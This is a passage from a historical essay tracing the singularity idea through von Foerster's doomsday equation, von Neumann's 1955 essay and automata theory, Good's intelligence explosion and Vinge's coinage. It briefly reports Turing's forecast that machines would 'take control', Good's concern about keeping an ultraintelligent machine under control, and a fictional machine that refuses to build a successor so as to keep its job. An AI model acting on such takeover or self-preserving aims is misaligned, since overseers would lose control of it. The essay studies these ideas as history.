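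A similar problem appears in derivations of the curve from more general equations. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) obtains the hyperbola by replacing an exponential with the first two terms of its series, which is accurate only while the population is small relative to the scale set by the equation. The approximation fails near the singularity, where the population is enormous, so there is no reason to trust the date calculated from the hyperbola. Under the full equation, the population grows even faster and would reach infinity sooner.

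The date is also sensitive to the details of the fit. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100 matches the data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical time at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic indices. They read it as a transition to a new kind of behaviour, which humanity might already have entered. Yakovenko's fit to figures for 1700 to 2000 gives 2030. He shows that the inverse of the population, 1/N, is almost a straight line from 1800 to 2000, and the date is where that line would hit zero.

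Yakovenko also finds that the years before 1700 follow a slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. The 1960 article claimed that Elizabeth I, given the formula and the evidence of her day, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from the past would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because he could not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. Lehman and colleagues disagree and fit one accelerating curve to the whole period from 10,000 BCE to the 1960s. Estimates of ancient populations are probably too rough to settle this, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat the hyperbola as a law of history.

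### The slowing of growth

The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. Writers date the failure differently, partly because they measure different things. Lehman and colleagues place the turning point in the mid-1960s, when the percentage growth rate stopped rising with population and began to fall. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues report that the divergence from real data became evident in the late 1970s. At about that time, the growth rate given by the formula first exceeded 2 per cent a year, while the actual rate had already fallen below that level. But the actual population was by then so far above the formula's curve that the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s, the decade in which the formula's success ended, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

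According to figures in *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population took more than 300 years to double to one billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach two billion and 48 years to reach four billion, in 1974. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, so the next one should have taken about 26 years, but it took 48. Shendruk calculates that if the formula had held, the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

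Lehman and colleagues link the turn in population growth to changes in women's lives. Fewer children died, new contraceptives gave women more control, and work and education made frequent births harder to manage. They object that the 1960 equation had no way for population growth to stop accelerating. Cohen makes a similar point to Gibbs, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

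That is true of the equation but not of the article, whose last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. It calculates that in 1960 this would have required cutting the birth rate to about half, with an average family of slightly more than two children. Hart reports that the world had 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 and has 16 now, and that the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2. The forecast proved wrong, and births fell by almost exactly the amount the article recommended. There is no evidence that von Foerster and his co-authors had much to do with the decline, and they were vague about the means. MacEachern wonders whether they had birth control or coercion in mind, and their suggestions included heavy taxes on families with more than two children. He also found a long letter to von Foerster from a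 pregnant woman in Nova Scotia who wanted the right to limit her family, and von Foerster's reply that he agreed wholeheartedly.

Several recent authors propose what might happen instead of the singularity. Yakovenko changes his formula so that 1/N starts rising again before it reaches zero, and predicts that the population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. His formula puts the peak at the old singularity by construction, so the data are not independent evidence for that date. Hart gives the more usual estimate of a peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest that the growth of artificial intelligence might avoid its own doomsday in the same way. The comparison is weak unless something would slow the growth of AI as millions of women slowed population growth by deciding to have fewer children.

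### The date passes

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a report on the original article, presented von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race", but one who relied on scholarly equations rather than mystical revelation. When the predicted Friday arrived, most writers were more interested in whether he had been serious. Reich's *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen* (2026) recalculated the formula against United Nations data for Swiss readers, and the BBC asked Hart to discuss it on the radio.

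In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026), Rocha, who had talked to von Foerster about the article, remembers it as tongue-in-cheek. He says von Foerster used the absurd infinity to show that a model with fixed laws is hopeless for a population that adapts, and that humanity should act before limited resources forced it to. MacEachern is less certain, because von Foerster never let on that he was joking in his published replies to critics. Von Foerster's papers do show that he worked on the article's effect. For example, a draft said that humanity would "choke" on 13 November 2026, and he and his coauthors changed this to being squeezed to death.

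The text supports Rocha, at least on the date. The authors also run the formula backwards, "deriving some fun" from it, and find that the population was one person about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began. They must have known when they published that result that their curve has limits. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also reads the "doomsday" as a wry way of saying that the trend would have to break well before then. The reasoning about cooperation and the proposal to reduce births, however, look sincere.

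The article also uses the word, referring to "the interesting singularity" that its formula produces in about 2027. A dated singularity in human history therefore appeared in a leading scientific journal twenty-two years before Vinge's column in *Omni*. The word here means a point on a graph, and the article mentions neither Ulam nor von Neumann. Of the claims that people now make under the name, the article's is a version of accelerating change. It has no prediction horizon, since the joke depends on knowing the future to the day, and it describes growth in the human population without any thinking machines. By November 2026 readers expected machines in a story about a singularity, and Hart subtitled hers "And for once, it's not the fault of AI."

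## Von Neumann's 1955 essay on surviving technology

In June 1955, five years before the doomsday equation, the business magazine *Fortune* published *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann's account of where accelerating technology was leading. The essay is the best evidence in his own words for what he may have meant in the conversation that Ulam recalled.

For its twenty-fifth anniversary, *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to imagine their country in 1980. Most of them looked forward to it. David Sarnoff, chairman of the electronics company RCA, wrote that all the material progress people knew would by then seem "a fumbling prelude". The Los Angeles Times' *Utopia lost* quotes this line and others in the same spirit. Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, singles out von Neumann's article as the exception. *Fortune* called his outlook "constructive pessimism" in a note about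 him, which it later reprinted with the opening of von Neumann (1955).

### Running out of room

Von Neumann begins by writing that "the great globe itself", a phrase from *The Tempest*, is in a "rapidly maturing crisis" because the world in which technology has to develop has become too small and too poorly organised. He attributes the crisis to technology's relation to geography and political organisation, not to accidents or human error.

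Von Neumann argues that at every stage the industrial revolution supplied more and cheaper energy, easier control of human actions, and faster communication. Each of these made the other two more effective, and together they sped up large-scale operations in industry, trade, politics and migration. People mostly used the added speed to do bigger things in the same amount of time, because human reaction times, habits, and other physiological and psychological factors set the pace of most activities.

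Suppose, for example, that a trader is willing to spend one day on a journey. If a coach covers 100 kilometres in a day and a train covers 1,000, the railway multiplies the radius of his business by ten and its area by a hundred. But no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a day, so a faster one would not enlarge the area he can reach.

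Von Neumann thought this growth in area had acted as a safety factor from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth. As long as industry had new territory to expand into and politics joined the world into larger units, there was room for the tensions that technology created. By 1955, he thought this room was running out. He saw the crisis developing clearly in the 1940s and traced some phases of it back to 1914. Technology had not reached any limit, so he expected it to keep accelerating in a world that could no longer absorb its effects by spreading them out, causing political instability.

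His evidence is mostly military. By 1940, even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was large enough. Since 1945, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Defenders also had less time to respond, since a minor invention in nuclear weapons could now decide a war before the other side had devised a countermeasure. In "Defense in Atomic War", a short article of the same year, he added that a defender would need an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks and would have to give it almost at the instant the trick occurred.

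The argument is less convincing outside war, because greater speed has often saved time. The telegraph cut the time a message took to cross the Atlantic from days to minutes, and machines let a factory make the same coat in fewer hours. Von Neumann claims only that speed enlarged areas of operation more than it saved time, and he does not try to measure either effect. He complains that the world is both too small and poorly organised, but people can fix only the second problem, so the crisis has a political solution if it has one at all. Although he chaired the government's missile committee, he did not suggest that space travel might provide more room.

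### Energy, automation and climate

Nuclear power was his main example of the changes to come. Reactors were about fifteen years old, and engineers had spent most of that time making plutonium for bombs. He expected a decade of serious industrial effort to make reactors much more economical, and thought that industry might later turn to more abundant nuclear reactions than fission. He wrote that "a few decades hence" energy "may be free", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemistry. He also expected factories to turn some elements into others on a large scale, which he called alchemy. This happens naturally in stars, but industry would have to do it in a much smaller space.

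Von Neumann also expected automation to develop quickly, whatever happened in nuclear technology. Its history went back to the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine, and had continued through the telephone relay and the vacuum tube to the semiconductor. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, up to five times as many crystals, and possibly more than 100,000 magnetic cores. They performed many millions of actions a second, with only a few errors expected in a day or a week. He was certain such machines would move on from scientific calculation and accounting to industrial control and to logistical and economic planning. But he described what they did as "regulated, preplanned actions", with people doing the planning.

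In "Defense in Atomic War", von Neumann writes that the overall capacity of these machines has probably "nearly doubled every year" since 1945, which he notes is a thousandfold increase over ten years. He knew of one case in which capacity had increased three or four thousandfold since 1946, which works out to a doubling about every nine months.

Von Neumann wrote this ten years before Gordon Moore reported that the number of components in an integrated circuit was doubling every year. *Moore's law* recounts that Moore lengthened the period to two years in 1975. The two men were measuring different things. Nobody had yet built an integrated circuit in 1955, and von Neumann did not define "capacity", which may cover the number of machines as well as their speed. He offered the doubling rate only as an example of how complex the weapons business had become, and he did not extrapolate it. Another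 twenty-five years of annual doubling would have multiplied capacity by about 33 million by 1980. Exponential growth of this kind has no finite-time singularity.

Climate control takes up more of the *Fortune* essay than automation does. Von Neumann writes that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil "may have" changed the atmosphere enough to account for a general warming of about one degree Fahrenheit, or 0.6 °C. Ellenberg omits the qualification and reports him as saying that fossil fuels had already warmed the world by a degree. Von Neumann presented the warming, like the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, as evidence that fairly modest causes could change the climate, not as a danger. He estimated that if Krakatoa's dust had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit, and that the last ice age had been only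 fifteen degrees colder than the present.

People could therefore change the climate on purpose. Spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field would make the ice reflect less sunlight and melt, and would cost about as much as building the railways had. The main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, but he thought that scientists would soon be able to do so. He had been interested in the subject since at least the end of 1945, when, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, he called a meeting of leading scientists in Princeton. They agreed that it might be possible to change the weather deliberately, and expected this to matter in the next war, in which a drought might, for example, ruin the Soviet harvest.

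According to an account on a University of Maryland website, the dark side of climate control led von Neumann to ask whether we can survive technology. The essay gives this some support. He predicts "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", and writes near the end that once global climate control is possible, present troubles may seem simple. But climate control cannot have been his only reason for asking, because he dates the start of the crisis to decades when nobody could control the climate.

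### The forecasts and what happened

Morson and Schapiro (2015), in *The Fabulous Future?*, judge the *Fortune* forecasts "almost comically off the mark". Their first example is von Neumann, whom they quote as predicting that energy "would be free". He had written "may" and allowed a few decades, which could extend well past 1980, but he was still wrong. Nuclear power produced 7.81 per cent of the world's electricity in 1980, according to IndexMundi's *World*, and its share peaked at 17.59 per cent in 1996. Its share is now about 9 per cent, and fossil fuels still produce about 57 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *The world is getting more of its electricity from renewables*.

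Von Neumann's prediction about climate control fared no better. According to the American Institute of Physics, the United States government was spending over $20 million a year on weather modification research in the early 1970s. The research never produced convincing results, and the government cut the budget drastically between 1972 and 1975. Von Neumann was right that armies would try it. The Department of Defense secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping that rain would bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud, but the operation failed. He was wrong to think that scientists would soon be able to predict the results of an intervention. Because they couldn't, there was a standing objection to larger schemes, such as a Soviet proposal to dam the Bering Strait and warm Siberia. Meanwhile, people continued to change the climate unintentionally by burning coal and oil.

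His forecasts about computers were much better. By 1980, companies and governments were using computers for industrial control, logistics and planning, as he had expected. Morson and Schapiro write that none of the contributors, "not even von Neumann", anticipated the information revolution. This is a little harsh, since he called progress in communicating information "explosive", but he gave the subject only a few paragraphs and did not foresee computers cheap enough to have at home.

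He was more cautious about politics, and thought it would be "presumptuous" to say firmly whether a war would come before 1980. He expected things to get more complicated when other countries made their full offensive power felt. By 1980, Britain, France and China had hydrogen bombs and India had tested a nuclear device. He also wrote that the crisis would "probably develop far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 arguably fits that forecast, but the forecast is so loose that it is hard to imagine what would have proved it wrong.

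### Why he rejected bans

According to von Neumann, all the technologies in the essay are useful but can also destroy, and the more useful they are, the more they can destabilise the world. Most also tend to have effects that reach from any point on Earth to any other. He concludes that the danger is "intrinsic" to technological power and does not come from one especially destructive invention. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, fairly describes the essay as about global catastrophic risks from emerging technologies.

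Von Neumann calls banning the worst technologies a "pseudosolution". He argues that the branches of technology and science depend on one another so much that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would be enough. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". He knew this from military secrecy, which tries to keep classified research apart from open research and succeeds for perhaps five years. That may be long enough for an army to benefit from a secret, but it is too short for a ban.

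Competition between countries makes a ban harder still. If a forbidden technique has military uses, a country gains by breaking the ban, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. But an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already resolved their conflicts, and then the ban would hardly be the solution. Von Neumann thought the most important obstacle was that prohibiting invention went against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He expected people to accept a ban only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent. Even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough, as the rapid recovery of industry in the worst-hit areas showed.

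These are good reasons to doubt that the world will ever ban a whole field of research, but countries have reached limited agreements without a world authority. In 1976, an international convention banned the hostile use of environmental modification. It restricted armies but not research, so it avoided the problem of separating useful techniques from harmful ones. Countries also gave up little by signing, since the technique had just failed in Vietnam. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a more serious counterexample, because nuclear weapons work and most countries have still done without them. Von Neumann could have replied that the treaty left the largest arsenals in place.

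Von Neumann would have preferred countries to give up war as a means of policy. But he noted that revulsion at war after the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later, and he doubted that practical arguments would be enough once memories of the Second had faded. People had often gone to war despite believing beforehand that the next war would be too destructive to fight. He wrote that the danger seemed real this time, but there was no guarantee that it would restrain people any better than a danger that had only seemed real.

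Von Neumann saw one remaining option, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which people would have to make from day to day or year to year. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and anyone looking for an automatically safe channel for it would be frustrated. He asked only for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". The advice fits his belief that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology were wrong. A complete plan made in advance would probably rest on wrong guesses, while people who take small steps can correct their mistakes.

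The difficulty is in making "correct" decisions year after year. If the world has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in any one year, it has a 78 per cent chance of avoiding it for twenty-five years and only about an even chance for seventy. Acceleration makes the odds worse if it brings more decisions every year and leaves less time for each. Von Neumann admitted that safety could only be relative, but he took some comfort from the fact that humanity had been through similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a species that had survived such tests could look back on them. He had also just argued that the Earth had become too small for the first time, which makes the earlier tests a poor guide to this one.

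### The essay beside Ulam's sentence

Both texts begin with acceleration. Ulam's sentence refers to the "ever accelerating progress of technology", and von Neumann writes that "technological evolution is still accelerating". This similarity means little on its own, because the speed of progress was a common theme in 1955, and Sarnoff was enthusiastic about it in the same series. Ulam also mentions changes in how people live, and von Neumann writes that even technological changes smaller than those he expected "profoundly transform political and social relationships".

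Both texts also combine acceleration with a limit, which is a more distinctive similarity. Ulam's limit is a point that history appears to be approaching, while von Neumann's is the size of the Earth, which the world has already reached or nearly so. Von Neumann is unlikely to have said that technology was heading for an infinite value, because he expected it to continue and worried about everything around it. This agrees well with the end of Ulam's sentence, in which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. In the essay, the division of the world into nations is in trouble because the new technology is "in total conflict" with existing geographical and political units. If the conversation was about the same crisis, the singularity was a political one that, on von Neumann's account, humanity would probably survive.

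The essay is much clearer about unpredictability than the memoir, where readers have to infer it from the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Von Neumann writes that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis will end, or what will follow it. This is a prediction horizon in the wide sense, but it covers only the political and social consequences. He was willing to forecast the technology, and was often wrong. He also thought that people had always been bad at predicting how new technology would affect society, so in his view foresight does not suddenly fail at one point.

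Neither text mentions machines that outthink people. The omission matters more in the essay, because its argument assumes that human reaction times determine how long a large operation takes. If machines made the decisions, extra speed could shorten the operation. Von Neumann had been working on the theory of automata for years and could easily have raised this possibility. The essay contains accelerating change and a limited version of the prediction horizon, but not the intelligence explosion.

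The essay shows that by 1955 von Neumann held views that a friend might reasonably have summed up in Ulam's words, but it does not show that Ulam was summing them up. No known source connects the essay with the conversation. Ulam knew the essay, since he cites it on climate control, but he does not mention it near the passage on the singularity. The agreement between the two texts is also weaker evidence because Ulam knew the essay. He wrote the memoir about two and a half years after it came out, and he may have remembered an older conversation in light of what he had since read.

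Because the conversation is undated, it may have taken place before the war. In that case, the two men could not have been discussing hydrogen bombs or machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes, and the essay would show only how von Neumann's ideas had developed since. The essay also does not use the word "singularity", but this is weak evidence against a connection, because *Fortune* was a magazine for businessmen and, by Ulam's account, von Neumann saved his mathematical remarks about history for other scientists.

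## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines and Good's intelligence explosion

In the *Fortune* essay, people plan everything that computers do. But von Neumann was writing for businessmen, and he had been talking to scientists about much stranger machines for seven years. Ulam remembered automata as one of the two usual subjects of his conversations with von Neumann. If the remark about a singularity had anything to do with thinking machines, the place to look for evidence is von Neumann's work on automata. Vinge thought it probably did not, writing in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann appears to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect".

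Von Neumann used "automaton" for any system, whether built or grown, that handles information by definite rules. He presented a theory of such systems on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California, a meeting about the brain. According to History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*, the lecture was the first of five works in which he tried to develop a mathematical theory for comparing computers with the human brain.

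In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the printed version of the lecture, von Neumann stressed how greatly computers differed from the human nervous system. He estimated that the nervous system had about ten billion neurons, while a computer had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements. Computers also had to be extraordinarily exact. A job worth giving to a fast machine took about a million multiplications of about a thousand elementary steps each, so the machine performed about a billion steps in a row. He estimated that an error in any of nearly 30 per cent of those steps could ruin the answer. He knew of nothing else people had made that depended on so many consecutive steps.

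### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Later in the lecture, von Neumann contrasted manufacturing with biological reproduction. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. This seems to be because a machine that builds another must hold full instructions for it as well as the equipment to carry them out. In a chain of machines building machines, each generation should therefore be simpler than the last. Yet animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some of their descendants have become more complicated. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, presents the self-reproducing automaton as his answer to this puzzle.

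He imagined a machine with a supply of loose parts around it, which it could pick up and join together. It had four components:

1. The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
2. The copier duplicates any description without acting on it.
3. The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
4. The description, a long string of symbols, specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

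When the machine runs, the controller passes the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can reproduce in turn.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to copy. If the constructor had to build everything from instructions, including the offspring's description, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. A copier avoids this problem because it can duplicate the symbols without interpreting them. The machine copies a description rather than inspecting and copying its own body because its parts would be moving while it examined them, whereas the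 symbols stay fixed.

Von Neumann compared the description with a gene, five years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Cells use DNA in both ways, copying it before they divide and following it when they make proteins. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who draws the same distinction when he says that genes describe the machinery that carries out their instructions but are not that machinery.

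A machine of this design would not need intelligence to reproduce, just as bacteria do not. If every machine made one copy a month, there would be more than a billion after thirty months, each exactly as capable as the first.

### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann went further in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which he never prepared for print. Arthur Burks, a philosopher who had worked with him on computer design, edited them from an imperfect transcript and published them in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann 1966). The last lecture is about hierarchy and evolution. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives its title as "Re-evaluation of the Problems of Complicated Automata".

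In this lecture, von Neumann claimed that complexity has a "critical size". Below it, construction is "degenerative" and automata can make only simpler automata, while above it construction "can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He had no good estimate of this size, but he thought an automaton built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach it, hundreds of times more than the computers of 1949 contained.

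For example, suppose the description covers a constructor, a copier, a controller and a pump, but the first machine has no pump. Its offspring will have one, and in that sense will be more complicated than its parent. But the next generation will be no more complicated, because it inherits the same description. Complexity can grow further only if the description changes, and von Neumann saw that random errors could change it. An error in the part about the constructor would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the part about the pump would give it a different pump, which all its descendants would inherit. Such errors correspond to mutations. If some of the new pumps help the machines survive and reproduce, natural selection will favour them.

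This argument shows that machines can produce more complicated machines, but the word "explosive" implies more than that. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and life on Earth took around three billion years to get from single cells to animals. Von Neumann admitted that he had no exact definition of complexity. A machine with a thousand pumps has more parts than one with a single pump, but it is not more intelligent. By "higher potentialities" he presumably meant that the later machines could do more, which the design allows but does not make likely.

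Even so, this passage is the closest he is known to have come to describing an intelligence explosion. He describes machines that build better machines, and a threshold above which the process can become explosive. But he was explaining how complicated organisms could have evolved from simpler ones, and he drew no conclusion about the future of humanity.

### Computers and brains

Von Neumann's last work on the subject was *The Computer and the Brain*. He wrote it in 1955 and 1956 for lectures at Yale, but he became too ill to finish it or give the lectures. In 1958, the year of Ulam's memoir, Yale University Press published the unfinished manuscript.

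In the book, he compared neurons with vacuum tubes and transistors. The artificial parts reacted about ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster, but neurons were a hundred million to a billion times smaller. A given volume of brain tissue could therefore perform about ten thousand times as many actions as the same volume of machine in the same time. He inferred that a brain does many things at once, while a computer does them mostly one after another.

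Von Neumann also thought that the brain calculates with low precision. Nerves represent a quantity by how often they fire, which he estimated is accurate to two or three decimal digits, while computers of the time worked with ten or twelve. At the brain's precision, errors would soon make the result of a long calculation useless, so the brain must use shorter chains of reasoning and a different method. He suggested that our logic and mathematics may be a secondary language, built on a primary one that the nervous system uses. Since nobody knew what this primary language was, a machine that thought as people do must have seemed a long way off.

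The book does not forecast that machines will overtake people, although von Neumann had the figures to make such a forecast. A ten-thousandfold gap closes after about thirteen doublings. If capacity for a given volume had continued to double every year, the rate he reported in 1955, machines would have matched brain tissue by about 1970, at least in the number of actions they could perform. There is no sign that he combined the two estimates, and his remarks about the brain's unknown language suggest that he would not have treated a count of actions as a measure of thought.

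Von Neumann does not seem to have thought intelligent machines were impossible. The physicist Edwin Jaynes recalled, long afterwards, a 1948 talk in Princeton at which someone objected that a machine could not really think. Von Neumann replied that if the objector would specify precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. However, a machine that can do any task people can specify may be no better at it than they are.

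Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, surveyed von Neumann's work on automata for the memorial issue of the *Bulletin* that Ulam also wrote for. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) describes problems ranging from what machines can decide in logic to how a machine might imitate "adaptation, self-reproduction and self-repair". He does not list superhuman intelligence among them. Von Neumann could have had thinking machines in mind when he talked with Ulam, since he thought about them for years, but he did not predict in any known text that they would overtake people.

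### Good's argument

I. J. Good did make that prediction. He had been the main statistician on the German ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. One of his superiors there was Alan Turing, who had founded the mathematical theory of computing machines. Good's best-known paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, the first at the University of California, Los Angeles.

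Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

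Good's definition and his premise about design are hard to dispute. If people can build a machine, a much better designer than any of them should be able to improve on it. But Good compares the machine with any single person, while large teams design computers. A machine that designs better than any one engineer might still design worse than the whole team, unless its owners could run many copies of it. The word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem, because Good does not discuss whether each step might be harder than the last.

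Good does answer two other objections. In a science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thinks that if people could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence at double the cost. This figure is a guess, and most of the argument's practical force depends on it, because the explosion might never begin if ultraintelligence cost a million times as much as ordinary ability.

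The definition is also stricter than the argument needs, because a machine that excelled at designing machines but was bad at poetry would start the same process. Good's earlier versions set lower thresholds. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggests that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". He had the rest of the argument by December 1958, when he gave a lecture at IBM. In the printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagines a machine that is merely "good enough" and costs perhaps 100 million dollars. People use it to design a better one, and at this point an "explosion" occurs. Machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody needs to work any more.

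Good said in the lecture that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", which would leave people very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured research on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers because early, limited successes would give people longer to adapt. His 1965 paper put much more weight on the benefits and opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

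Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1988. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. His guess about the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would have many units working in parallel and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Good (1962) had already suggested that programming alone might not be enough and that the machine might need a structure like the brain's.

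Good's argument does not depend on accelerating change. He does not extrapolate from past technological progress, and the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to the explosion whether that progress had been fast or slow. But he does put a prediction horizon after the explosion, which he says will transform society "in an unimaginable way". He writes of the machines that ultraintelligent machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His paper therefore contains two of the three claims now made under the name of the singularity, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, without using the word.

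### How far a line of descent can be shown

The two mechanisms differ in what drives the improvement. In von Neumann's theory, machines build other machines from descriptions, random errors alter the descriptions, and no machine needs to understand what it is building. Good's machine understands machines better than any person does and improves them on purpose. It need not reproduce, since it could rebuild itself or give its designs to human engineers. Good pointed out the advantage of deliberate improvement in the 1958 lecture, where he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and contrasted it with selection under intelligent control. Von Neumann's theory shows that a machine can in principle build one more complicated than itself. This removes a possible objection to Good's argument, but Good does not use it for this purpose.

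Von Neumann's and Good's vocabularies are more alike than the mechanisms they describe. In his 1949 Illinois lectures, von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" above which construction can become "explosive", and nine years later Good used "critical size" and "explosion" within two paragraphs. The lectures were not published until 1966, so Good could not have taken the words from the book. He could have read the Hixon lecture, which was in print by 1951, but there von Neumann wrote of a minimum level of complication instead. Von Neumann used "critical size" for the size at which machines can reproduce without becoming simpler, while Good used it for the size at which a mechanical brain becomes really useful.

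Both words were common after the atomic bomb. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had already compared most human minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away. He thought a few minds were above critical size, so that an idea presented to one of them may lead to a whole theory of further ideas, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too. Good is much more likely to have known this paper than an unpublished lecture in Illinois.

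Good's references do not suggest that the idea came from von Neumann either. For the intelligence explosion, he cites only his own 1951 review, 1958 lecture and 1962 essay. Von Neumann does not appear among the more than one hundred references in the 1965 paper, although von Foerster does, as an editor of a conference volume. This is only weak evidence that Good arrived at the idea independently, because 29 of the references are to his own work and he does not cite Turing, whom he knew well. Good also knew some of von Neumann's work on automata. His 1958 lecture cites a 1956 paper by von Neumann on how to get reliable results from unreliable components, but Good uses it to discuss how brains keep working when cells fail, eleven pages before he discusses the intelligence explosion.

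Good and von Neumann also had a chance to meet in the summer of 1955, when Good was a visiting research associate professor at Princeton, according to the IEEE Computer Society. Von Neumann was by then working for the government and falling ill. They may have talked, but no known record shows that they discussed machines designing machines. Good had published his threshold for superior machines four years earlier, so a conversation in 1955 could only have added to an idea he already had.

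Turing is a likelier influence on Good. Donald Michie, a younger codebreaker, later recalled discussing machine intelligence with both men at Bletchley. In about 1951 Turing told a society in Manchester, in a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machines had begun to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect "the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Von Neumann was still alive at the time, but he is not known to have made such a prediction himself. Turing's machines surpass humans through learning and conversation, however, and the talk does not describe them designing their successors, an idea that Good, on the surviving evidence, added himself.

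## How Vernor Vinge came to the word and how the quotation spread

Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machines. Ulam had written of a singularity in 1958 but did not mention machines, and Good used a different term, "intelligence explosion", in 1965. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, and wrote mostly in the summer and at Christmas.

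### A panel in Pittsburgh and a column in *Omni*

Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in January 2001 that he first used the term in 1982, "on a scientific panel". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its entry for *Singularity*. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for *Strange Horizons*, he said the panel was at AAAI-82, the annual meeting of the main American society for research on artificial intelligence. According to the society, AAAI, the meeting took place from 18 to 20 August 1982 at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. Its page on the meeting names the organisers but no panels, so the evidence for Vinge's remark is his own recollection. His accounts agree on the year, though he gave all of them at least eighteen years afterwards.

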